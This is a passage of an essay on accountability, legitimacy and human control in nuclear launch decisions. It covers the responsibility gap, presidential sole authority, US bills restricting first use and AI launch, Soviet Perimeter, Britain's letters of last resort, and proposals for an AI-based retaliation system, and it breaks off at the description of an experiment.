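An officer's oath binds him to obey lawful orders, and since the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, international law has not accepted obedience as a full defence for atrocities. In principle, a launch officer could therefore be guilty of taking part in an unlawful attack, yet the Air Force refused to tell him how anyone would know that an order was lawful. Hering said that "you really don't know at the time of key turning" whether you are keeping your oath. In practice, only officers who hesitated were held to account.

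The Air Force had a serious reason for wanting obedience. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts that the United States will respond. An adversary who knew that every crew would examine its conscience might hope that enough of them would refuse. Crews are also poorly placed to judge an order, since they have about a minute and a set of matching codes. This is a good reply to Hering's position as Dougherty described it, but a weaker one to Hering's own account, because a crew that knew a second official had to agree to the order would be no freer to refuse it. The Air Force may have had no reassuring answer to give, since a president needs nobody's consent to order a launch.

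### The responsibility gap

Hering objected to having to take part in an act that he could not judge. Philosophers have based an argument about machines on a similar idea, that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for what he could neither foresee nor control. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

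1. A person is responsible for a harm only if he knew, or should have known, what he was bringing about, and could have acted otherwise. Philosophers call these the conditions of knowledge and control.
2. A learning machine forms its own rules from data and experience. In new circumstances, it may do things that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted or prevented.
3. When such behaviour causes harm, the makers and users fail both conditions, so holding them responsible would be unfair.
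4. The machine cannot be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that nobody can punish it, because it cannot suffer.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody who is responsible for them.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. Sparrow added that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical.

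Nuclear planners generally do not propose letting a machine decide to launch, so a person would still take the last step. But responsibility can become unclear earlier, through the advice that person receives. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on tactical nuclear weapons, imagines a system called Prometheus that advises a president to set off a small nuclear weapon under the sea as a warning. The system estimates a 73.7% chance of deterring the enemy and a 14.2% risk of escalation. The article considers whether the military operator, the developers or the system itself would be responsible if the president agreed and the war escalated. It concludes that humans must stay accountable as the final decision makers, and that transparent systems would let investigators reconstruct how the advice came about.

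The president in that story meets part of the knowledge condition. She knows that she is using a nuclear weapon, and she can say no, so it would be wrong to call her blameless. But she cannot know whether the 14.2% figure means anything. No war between nuclear-armed states has ever escalated to nuclear use, so the figure must come from war games and assumptions, and the decimal point makes it look more exact than it is. She is responsible for using the weapon, but she asked for advice in order to weigh the risk and is still in a poor position to do so.

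### Do commanders and designers remain responsible?

The usual reply is that people are not blameless just because a system behaves unpredictably. Someone who fires a rifle into a wood without looking cannot predict whom he will hit, but we blame him because he knows that he cannot. A commander who uses a system he knows to be unpredictable is in much the same position.

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, develops this reply in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks everyone in the chain is accountable to some degree, including the engineer who designed the system and the official who bought it. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who bombs a van full of civilians after honestly misreading the signs faces different consequences from one who acts recklessly. In the same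 way, an engineer who followed established procedures bears a different responsibility from one who ignored a known fault. Santoro wants military law to cover these new roles explicitly.

Santoro also argues that the main decisions belong at the design stage. Any system that looks for targets must balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of attacking innocent people. He thinks commanders should settle that balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to an operator under fire who knows no more than the machine. He still wants people to monitor the system for signs of general failure, but not to approve each target.

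Santoro's reply closes much of the gap, because "the machine did it" excuses nobody who chose to rely on the machine. But even on his own scale of blame, a city could be destroyed when everyone involved had made at most an honest mistake. This could happen if the engineers followed every procedure, the purchasing officials checked everything they could, and the commander honestly believed the output. It could also happen without AI. If Stanislav Petrov had trusted his screen in 1983 and a launch had followed, he too would have made an honest mistake. People have always been able to cause disasters for which nobody deserves much punishment, so the lack of a guilty person is a weak reason for keeping machines out of nuclear decisions.

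Santoro's argument about design applies less well to nuclear use. He writes about conventional targeting, where similar decisions recur, so engineers can count how often a system mistakes an ordinary van for a threat, and commanders can choose an acceptable rate. The decision whether to kill a million people to stop an invasion is unlikely to arise twice in the same form, and it can't be settled by an error rate. The designers could at most encode someone's earlier opinion, which is the difficulty with any arrangement for retaliation that leaders set up in advance.

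### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed, and they received much of the blame. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in manual control, stalled the aircraft. Many reports blamed pilot error, but Elish points out that years of flying with automation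 had left pilots little practice in taking manual control. Petrov's reprimand over his logbook and the story blaming a technician for the 1979 NORAD alarm are milder examples.

A person who gives nominal approval can easily become a moral crumple zone. Herbert Lin's leader at the screen has his name on the order, so it is clear whom to accuse. But if he could not check the recommendation and had no practical freedom to reject it, he meets neither of the conditions with which the responsibility gap argument begins. His signature leaves the gap open and makes it harder to see, because investigators would have a culprit and might stop looking.

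The legal researcher Rosa Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, describes how this happens in conventional targeting. Some AI systems combine satellite images, sensor data and phone signals to produce a list of recommended targets. An operator who authorises a target from the list has lost the context that gave the data their meaning, and Villar calls the approval a "nominal input" without legal or moral reflection. On her account, the damage occurs when the system itself turns the information into a target. She does not object to systems that gather and display information, because they leave the operator free to work out which people or objects are lawful targets. A nuclear equivalent might show a president where the incoming missiles are and how many people live near each proposed target, without ranking the options.

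A leader's approval can be nominal even when no machine is involved. Wellerstein told Radiolab that nobody asked President Truman in 1945 whether to use the atomic bomb on Japan. His officials assumed that he would use it and told him it was happening. Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "purely military" and that women and children would not be victims. When he learned how many civilians had died at Hiroshima, and that a third bomb would soon be ready, he ordered the military to drop no more without his express permission. Nobody can be sure what Truman understood beforehand, and he could have asked. But if Wellerstein is right, Truman, who announced the bombing and is widely held responsible for it, did much of his weighing after the first two bombs had fallen.

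The term fits a head of government less well than a control-room operator. The Three Mile Island operators did not design their panel, but a president has years in office to read the war plans, rehearse the conference call and demand better information. If he has done none of this and then signs whatever a screen recommends, he was not free in those six minutes, but he is responsible for having accepted the arrangement during the years when he could have changed it. The launch crew has no such power, and Hering lost his job when he tried to question the arrangement.

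### Answering for a nuclear war

Accountability after the fact requires someone to investigate the decision. After a large nuclear exchange, there might be no working court, legislature or press in the countries that fought, and computer logs might not survive for investigators to read. The transparency that *AI In The Line Of Fire* recommends would still help before a decision by showing a leader the assumptions behind the advice, but it could help establish responsibility afterward only if an inquiry took place.

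After a more limited use, such as one weapon dropped on an opponent without nuclear arms, the attacking state's institutions would probably survive, and voters could remove the leader who ordered it. Prosecution is less certain, because the leader's government might protect him. Most of the dead would be foreigners, who would have had no vote. Even so, accountability is valuable partly because a leader who expects to face an inquiry has a reason to think carefully. This incentive weakens as the war grows, and is weakest for a leader who believes that nobody will be left to judge him.

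A president who ordered a nuclear war and survived alone in a bunker would still be responsible for it, even if no court existed to try him and nobody was left to accuse him. But he would face no public consequences, so a safeguard that works through punishment is nearly worthless for the largest wars. In those wars, the responsibility reason for having a human decide rests almost entirely on whether someone weighed the killing before giving the order.

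### An order that passes through many hands

Nuclear launches involve many people. When a large organisation does something terrible, each member can point to someone else, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. One tempting answer is to divide responsibility equally, so that each of a hundred participants bears a hundredth.

When a Minuteman crew turns its keys, it sends what the Air Force calls a "launch vote", and two votes from different crews launch the missiles. If the crews in all five of a squadron's control centres vote, each can truthfully say that the missiles would have launched without it. In Slate, Rosenbaum imagines a crew member reasoning this way, telling himself that refusing would save only a few million out of tens of millions. If this excused one crew, it would excuse all five, and nobody in the squadron would be responsible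 for the launch. The better view is that anyone who knowingly takes part is responsible for the whole act, however many others take part.

The people in the chain differ in how much they knew and could have changed. By that measure the president bears the most responsibility, the advisers who kept quiet bear a good deal, and the crews bear much less, because they could not tell a justified order from an unjustified one. AI adds more people to the chain, such as those who chose the training data and tested the model. They may know a great deal about the system but nothing about the war in which a leader will use it.

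A long chain of command also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has weighed the moral question. Wellerstein, trying to find out who might question a president, imagined an officer one level above the launch crew who concludes that an order must be legitimate because it came from the generals. A president could similarly trust that the staff who wrote the options had already considered whom each option would kill. The staff may have left that question to the president because he would make the choice. An AI system that ranks the options gives each of them another reason to assume that the question has been properly considered.

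The responsibility reason therefore requires a particular person, whom the others can name in advance, to decide whether a state uses nuclear weapons. That person must know roughly how many people the attack would kill, what it is supposed to achieve and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing yet, and must have enough time to consider them. A launch decision made within six minutes hardly meets these requirements, with or without AI. The president can do much of the work in peacetime by examining the plans themselves instead of a summary. The rest depends on having enough time when the decision comes. William Perry, a former defence secretary, has proposed giving up land-based missiles because submarines and aircraft do not force a president to decide within minutes.

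Crews need less because they do not have to judge the war for themselves, though they should still refuse a plainly criminal order. Hering said he would have been content to learn that somebody other than the president had to weigh the order before it reached him.

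## The US president's sole authority: political legitimacy

Only the US president has to evaluate a nuclear order, though Hering had hoped that someone else did too. Officials deliberately left the decision to one person because they wanted to stop soldiers from deciding for themselves when to use the bomb, which was a different danger from the one that worried Hering.

### How the decision came to the president

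President Truman's approval in 1945 covered more than one atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme that built the weapons, drafted the order of 25 July, and Truman and his war secretary approved it. According to Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, the order was open-ended, and the air force was to drop further bombs on Japanese cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The number of cities destroyed would depend on how fast the staff worked and how long Japan held out.

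On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves wrote to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that a third bomb would be ready earlier than planned and that the air force could drop it in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President" (Marshall Foundation, *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*, 2023). Truman, horrified by the number of dead, told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, treats Marshall's note as evidence that Truman was taking personal control of any future use.

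Under the July order, the bombing would continue until someone stopped it. The note reversed that default, and after 10 August no bomb could be dropped until the president authorized it. People made the decisions under both arrangements, since officers chose the day and target and crews flew the aircraft, but the note made the president's decision necessary.

Congress put civilian control into law within a year, as Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount in *A Sobering Duty*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian commission, and the armed forces could have them only if the president directed it. The current version of that rule, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), lets the president have weapons delivered to the military for whatever use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". The rule covers who holds the weapons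 and does not name who may order their use, but this made little difference while the military had no bombs of its own. In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused and told his defence secretary that he did not want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

That September the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior advisers on foreign and military policy, adopted a paper, NSC-30, on the use of atomic weapons. It said the president would decide on their use "when he considers such decision to be required". The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* calls this the first formal statement of sole authority. The armed forces did gain custody of most of the weapons during the 1950s, and from the 1960s coded locks took over some of the functions of civilian custody.

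Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that sole authority was partly meant to prevent rogue commanders from launching without permission. People now object to it mainly because it sets so few limits on the president.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about where the president's sole authority comes from. The Congressional Research Service says it is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it rests largely on policy tradition, and Brookings adds the statutes on custody. The disagreement matters because Congress cannot take away a power that the Constitution gives to the president, but it has much more room to regulate one that grew out of a policy paper.

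### What other officials can do

According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the president's commanders nor Congress can overrule his order to use nuclear weapons. General John Hyten told senators at his confirmation hearing that as head of Strategic Command he would advise the president, who had the authority to order a launch.

In January 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was worried about President Trump's state of mind and told officers in the Pentagon's war room to make sure he was involved in any launch, according to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Soon after their report, Milley wrote in a September 2021 memorandum to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". He would take part in a conference to authenticate the president's order and ensure that the president was "fully informed".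 The two roles are hard to keep separate in practice, because if officers would not act until Milley had joined the call, he could delay an order that he had no authority to stop.

The law of war provides a firmer ground for objecting. General Robert Kehler, another former head of Strategic Command, has written that members of the military must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". An attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. An order to destroy a city out of anger would fail all three tests. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Hyten said at a security conference in November 2017 that he would tell the president an order was illegal,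 the president would ask what would be legal, and the two would work out other options. This limits the kind of attack a president can order, but it does little to stop a president who is determined to use nuclear weapons and willing to accept a smaller target.

Other officials could try to remove the president instead. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to do his job, and the vice president then takes over. They might manage this during a slow crisis, if they agreed and saw the danger coming, but they could not do it between an order and a launch.

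### The hearing of 14 November 2017

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing by any congressional committee since 1976 on the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Trump had been threatening North Korea, and a month earlier the committee's Republican chairman, Bob Corker, had warned that Trump might be putting the country on a path to world war. Corker nevertheless opened the hearing by insisting that it was "not specific to anybody". The Democrat Chris Murphy spoke openly about Trump, saying he worried that a volatile president might order a strike "wildly out of step with U.S. national security interests", according to *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority* (2017), a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News.

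The witnesses were Kehler, former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, and Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver. All three said the system already had safeguards and urged Congress to be careful about changing it.

Kehler told the committee that the military does not follow orders blindly and that commanders would have to refuse orders they thought illegal, including nuclear ones. When senators asked how that would work, he answered that he would say he had a question and was not ready to proceed. Asked what would happen next, he said he did not know.

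McKeon said that if a commander balked, the president could have the defence secretary order him to go ahead, and if he still resisted, the president could get a new defence secretary or a new commander. A refusal would gain time, perhaps a lot in a peacetime crisis. But it would not be a veto, because the president could replace the official with someone who might agree to launch.

Feaver explained why such officials had no veto by describing the "always/never dilemma", which The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) summarizes. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, or they will deter nobody, and they must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can make it harder to meet the other. Giving a second person a veto would make an improper launch less likely, but it would also give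 an enemy one more person to kill, cut off or intimidate.

He also distinguished between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the first case, officers have detected an attack and need a decision quickly. In the second, the president wants to strike and the officers are hearing about it for the first time, so they have reason to ask questions and probably have time to do so. The witnesses' reassurances were much more convincing about the second case.

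The Globe Post (2017) reported that senators and witnesses at the hearing agreed that the president had full authority to respond to a nuclear attack that was under way or imminent. The word "imminent" is broad enough that a president who believed North Korea was about to launch could call his own first strike a response to an imminent attack, and he would be relying on intelligence that Congress had not seen.

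### Scarry's objection and the case for sole authority

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard literary scholar who writes about war and law, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the president's sole authority lacks democratic consent whoever is in office. In her view, a government may take its people into war only if they agree, and on her reading the US Constitution requires that agreement from two sources. Congress must debate and declare war, and the population must be willing to fight it. Scarry reads the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power among citizens, so that leaders cannot carry on a war that enough people refuse to join. Her example is the soldiers who deserted the Confederate army during the American Civil War.

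Nuclear weapons do away with both kinds of consent. The president can launch them without a vote in Congress and needs only a few crews, not an army of willing citizens. Scarry compares this power to a monarch's. In her view, choosing a wiser president would not help, just as a kind king does not turn a monarchy into a democracy. She wants the weapons abolished, since even requiring a vote in Congress would restore only the first kind of consent.

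Scarry's argument about Congress is stronger than her argument about the Second Amendment. Few lawyers share her reading of the amendment, and modern states fight conventional wars with small professional forces too. The obvious objection to the argument about Congress is that the United States has fought many wars since 1942 without declaring any of them. Scarry blames nuclear weapons for part of this decline, because presidents who could destroy a country on their own came to see asking Congress as a courtesy. Whether or not she is right about the cause, Congress could cut off money for the war in Vietnam, and eventually did restrict it, while a large nuclear strike would leave little for Congress to restrict.

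Defenders of sole authority often start with the need for speed. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said that the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." According to the Congressional Research Service, even people who want reform agree that a president could not consult Congress with missiles on their way. But the need for speed does not justify sole authority over a first strike, where the president chooses the timing. Defenders might answer that a debate in Congress would warn the enemy, but the president could avoid this by consulting a small group in secret.

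The second defence is deterrence. For retaliation, the argument is the same as the one for obedient launch crews, but for first use it concerns allies. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly so that a country considering invading an American ally must take that risk into account. If the president needed Congress's approval, an attacker might bet that Congress would refuse to risk American cities for a foreign one. This seems to be the best argument for leaving the president free to strike first. Its strength depends on how much allies' safety rests on that threat and how much on American conventional forces, and strategists still disagree about this.

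The third defence is that the president has a mandate. Only the president and vice president win office in a national election, and voters know, or could easily find out, that the winner will control the nuclear arsenal. This mandate gives the president a better claim to decide than a general has, but it is less clear that it gives him a better claim than Congress, whose members also won elections and which has the constitutional power to declare war. The president's authority also comes from lawfully holding the office, whether or not he was elected to it. Gerald Ford was appointed vice president and succeeded to the presidency in August 1974, and from then on he could order a nuclear attack although no national electorate had ever voted for him.

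### Two bills

Two Democrats, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, have led efforts in Congress to write both concerns, about the president and about machines, into law. One bill is about which institution decides on the first use of nuclear weapons, and the other is about whether a human decides at all.

The current version of the first is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Its findings include the claim that the decision to go to war must be made "by the representatives of the people and not by a single person", which is close to Scarry's position. The bill would deny federal money for any first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike in the declaration.

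Under the bill, a strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. The bill leaves open whether missiles still in flight count as a strike. If they do not, the president could not launch before the warheads landed without Congress, which would remove the option that the rapid launch procedure was designed to provide. If they do, the two officials would be confirming a warning, with the risks of error that the false alarms of the Cold War revealed, and would in effect be deciding whether Congress had a say. If they merely passed on an AI system's assessment of the warning, that assessment would determine whether the president needed Congress's approval, which is a constitutional question.

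Markey introduced the bill in the Senate on 22 January 2025 with six cosponsors, five Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. Lieu introduced it in the House the next day. Versions of the bill have existed for years, including one announced by the Office of Senator Edward Markey in *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023). Markey also drafted it as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The latest step listed for the House version in wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) is its referral to two committees. Milder proposals are also before Congress. One would only require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order to use a nuclear weapon when Congress has not declared war.

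The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act drew support from both parties. Markey and Lieu introduced it in spring 2023 with the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck. The House version had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The act would have denied federal money for autonomous weapons systems that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without "meaningful human control". Common Dreams quoted Markey as saying that humans, "not robots", should hold the power to launch. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the 2023 act as defunct, and its sponsors do not seem to have reintroduced it under that name.

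Its main idea is in the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. In June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on military AI, and the Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, put most of it into the draft. The draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This is stronger than Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which is a statement of policy, but narrower than the 2023 bill. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too, so an AI system could still choose targets as long as it did not decide to launch.

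The draft was still not law in November 2026. On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew a motion to take up the bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, with little time left and Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

The two ideas are independent. If Congress declared war and authorised a nuclear strike, but the Pentagon let an AI system choose the moment, that would satisfy the first bill and violate the second. A president who ordered a first strike without authorisation from Congress and with no AI involved would satisfy the second bill and violate the first.

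The ban on AI has gone further because it takes no power away from any president, and nobody in Washington is publicly asking to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The first-use bill would take some power from every future president. But it is more relevant to the legitimacy reason, because a ban on machines leaves open which human may decide.

### What legitimacy requires

Suppose an officer like Truman's lieutenant colonel controls a nuclear weapon and becomes convinced that war is coming and that the president is too timid to strike first. He gets around the locks and launches. He has thought about it and no machine advised him, so he would not have broken a law that only required a human to decide. But he has taken a decision that belongs to the whole country.

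Political legitimacy therefore requires a particular office-holder, or a body such as Congress, to make the decision, rather than just any human. Britain's commitment to "human political control" comes closer to this than most official promises. It is harder to settle what the office-holder must do.

On a thin reading of political legitimacy, it is enough that the right person authorises the launch. The codes on the president's card and in the crews' safes check this carefully, but they do not show whether the president understood the order or was sober when he gave it. Nominal approval therefore passes this test. An order from Trump, the president Murphy feared in 2017, would also have passed, since nobody doubted that he held the office.

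On a more demanding reading, the president must also deliberate and be able to refuse. NSC-30 leans this way, because it has the chief executive decide when he "considers" it necessary. So does Milley's account of a conference meant to leave the president fully informed. The reasoning is that voters choose a president to exercise judgment on their behalf. If the president approves whatever appears on the screen, their choice makes no difference to the outcome.

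A formal signature can complete a legitimate decision that others have made, but it cannot make the decision legitimate if they had no right to make it. A defender of the thin reading could object that political leaders constantly sign things they have not read. The British monarch, for example, in practice cannot refuse assent to an act of Parliament, and nobody thinks this makes the laws illegitimate. But Parliament has already debated and voted on those laws, so people with political authority have done the deliberating. When a president signs what a machine or a planning staff has recommended, nobody with that authority has deliberated.

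The thick reading may rule out too much. A president with six minutes can barely deliberate, so under a strict version of the test almost any launch under attack would be illegitimate, even if the enemy really had fired first. The sensible answer is to count his peacetime work on the war plans, as with the responsibility reason. He also needs the practical freedom to wait, which neither the codes nor a ban on AI provides.

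## Retaliation after the leaders are dead: Perimeter and the British letters of last resort

A president with six minutes to decide must hurry because an attack may be about to kill him. If he could be sure that someone would retaliate after his death, he could wait to find out whether the attack was real. The Soviet Union and Britain both arranged for such retaliation. In both systems, political leaders act before the attack and leave the rest to officers far from the capital. Two American strategists have proposed giving those officers' job to a machine.

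### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leaders in Moscow before they could order a response. They built a system called Perimeter to deal with this, and it entered service in January 1985. Western writers often call it Dead Hand.

Perimeter stayed off in peacetime. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis without launching anything. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that the system then used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether its communications link to the leaders still worked. If the link worked, the decision stayed with the leaders. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer on duty in a protected bunker.

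The officers in the bunker could then fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket fired from southern Russia relayed an order that launched a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The United States also had command rockets, but relied on people to decide when to fire them.

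Former Soviet officers have disagreed about whether Perimeter could launch without the people in the bunker. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had held a senior post in the missile forces, said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch automatically, even if every command centre was gone. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system, said that the duty officers had to act. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich, reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Most later writers follow Yarynich. Schwartz and Horowitz, for example, call the system semi-autonomous. Both officers could be partly right if engineers designed an automatic mode that never entered service, but nobody outside Russia can check.

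Outsiders know even less about Perimeter's present state. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that it still existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media. Neither man said whether Russia had changed the sensors or the officers' role.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and most Western specialists learned of it only after the Cold War. According to Yarynich, its purpose was to give Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their acting in time. This would explain the secrecy better than deterrence does, since the United States could not be deterred by a system it did not know about. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter made a false alarm of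 the kind Petrov faced less dangerous.

### The letters of last resort

In Britain the prime minister makes the choice in peacetime. Soon after a prime minister takes office, the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, explains what damage a Trident missile could do. The prime minister then writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each of Britain's ballistic missile submarines. The letters stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

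The prime minister is commonly reported to have four options when writing the letter: instruct the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia.

A commander may open the letter only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister also names deputies who can make the decision if he or she is killed, so the commander has to conclude that the deputies are gone as well. The navy does not publish the tests the commander applies. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of them is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Because the submarine is hidden, its commander can keep listening for signals long after a president expecting incoming missiles would have had to act.

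Former prime ministers have said little about what they wrote, but some have described the choice. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that he would have ordered the use of nuclear weapons if he had thought it necessary, and that he could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Denis Healey, his chosen deputy for the decision, later said that he would not have retaliated. John Major recalled writing the letters as one of the shocks of his first days in office. In 2016 Theresa May, then prime minister, told Parliament that she would be willing to authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, but she was speaking about nuclear use in general and did not reveal what her letters said.

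### What the officers can add

The letters do well on legitimacy. The prime minister holds the highest political office, has a briefing and some days to think, and is free to order no retaliation. That satisfies even the thick reading of legitimacy, which requires the office-holder to deliberate as well as sign. The exception is a letter telling the commander to use his own judgment. The prime minister has authority to delegate the decision, but an unelected naval officer then makes it.

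Perimeter meets only the thin reading. Soviet leaders, who had not won a free election, would have authorised the system by switching it on. The duty officers held no political office, and would have gained the power to launch because a communications link had failed.

A prime minister writing at a desk is much better placed to take responsibility than a president on an emergency call. But the letter has to cover attacks that the writer cannot foresee. The same instruction would apply to a deliberate strike that killed most of the population and to an accidental one that destroyed London and the government. The attacker might be a state that nobody suspected when the prime minister wrote the letter, and the commander might not know who it was. American launch trainees who pledged to obey any valid order faced a similar difficulty, although, unlike a prime minister, they could not set the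 terms. Soviet leaders would have switched on Perimeter during a particular crisis, so they would have known more about the likely enemy, but not how large the attack would be or whether the survivors would gain anything from a reply.

Both arrangements avoid the type of mistake that caused Cold War false alarms, such as reading sunlight on clouds as a missile launch. Perimeter waited for explosions, and a British commander waits for evidence that the government has gone. Both could still fail if silence is wrongly taken to mean that the leaders are dead. Perimeter's two conditions were less independent than they look, because one nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, might have both set off the sensors and cut the link.

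The letter leaves the submarine commander to check for error, and he can listen to civilian radio, search for other signals and wait. The officers in the Perimeter bunker would have known that the sensors had registered an explosion and that nobody in Moscow was answering, but the machine had that information too. They could hardly have caught a mistake, so their approval would have been close to nominal. They mattered mainly because they could refuse. An officer might have decided that destroying American cities would not help anyone left alive in the Soviet Union. Nobody knows how likely this was, and a planner who cared only about certain retaliation would have counted the possibility as a fault.

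### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States develop "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their reasoning, hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave an American president less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before he could give an order. A machine certain to retaliate would remove that hope. On this view, a human decider is dangerous because an enemy might kill, isolate or confuse him, or might expect him to lose his nerve.

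The idea that giving up control can help comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows that he can no longer swerve. Threats of nuclear retaliation have a similar credibility problem. Retaliating may be pointless or suicidal when the time comes, so an enemy may doubt that a sane leader would do it. A computer would retaliate even if it were pointless, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

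The weakest step in the argument is the claim that retaliation has to be certain. A modest chance of losing its own cities should be enough to deter almost any government from striking first, and American submarines at sea already provide much more than a modest chance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend strengthening forces that can survive an attack, because states that trust those forces have less reason to automate. If the fear is that the president will die first, an older remedy is delegation. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch in some circumstances. Delegation weakens civilian control, but a person can still refuse to launch.

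The risks of an automatic system are easier to document than its benefits. A learning system would have to train on simulated attacks, so whoever designed the simulations could build their own fears into the system. The Soviet computer program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective information that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression, and this contributed to the Soviet alarm over Able Archer in 1983. An enemy could also attack the software. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics, some of whom could hack the other side's nuclear command system. Many did so in a tense crisis, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability chose to launch a nuclear attack.

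A government would also find it hard to convince an enemy that the system existed. Schelling's driver throws the wheel out where the other driver can see it, but a government would be reluctant to show anyone its source code, which might reveal a weakness. It could also gain by claiming to have a system it had never built. Schwartz and Horowitz think that such a claim might still carry some weight, particularly from an autocrat known to distrust his own army, and that a target might respond to the mere possibility that the system existed.

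### An experiment on members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Their scenario involves aggression, whereas Perimeter's purpose is defensive. It is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read this ambiguous version and answered questions about it.

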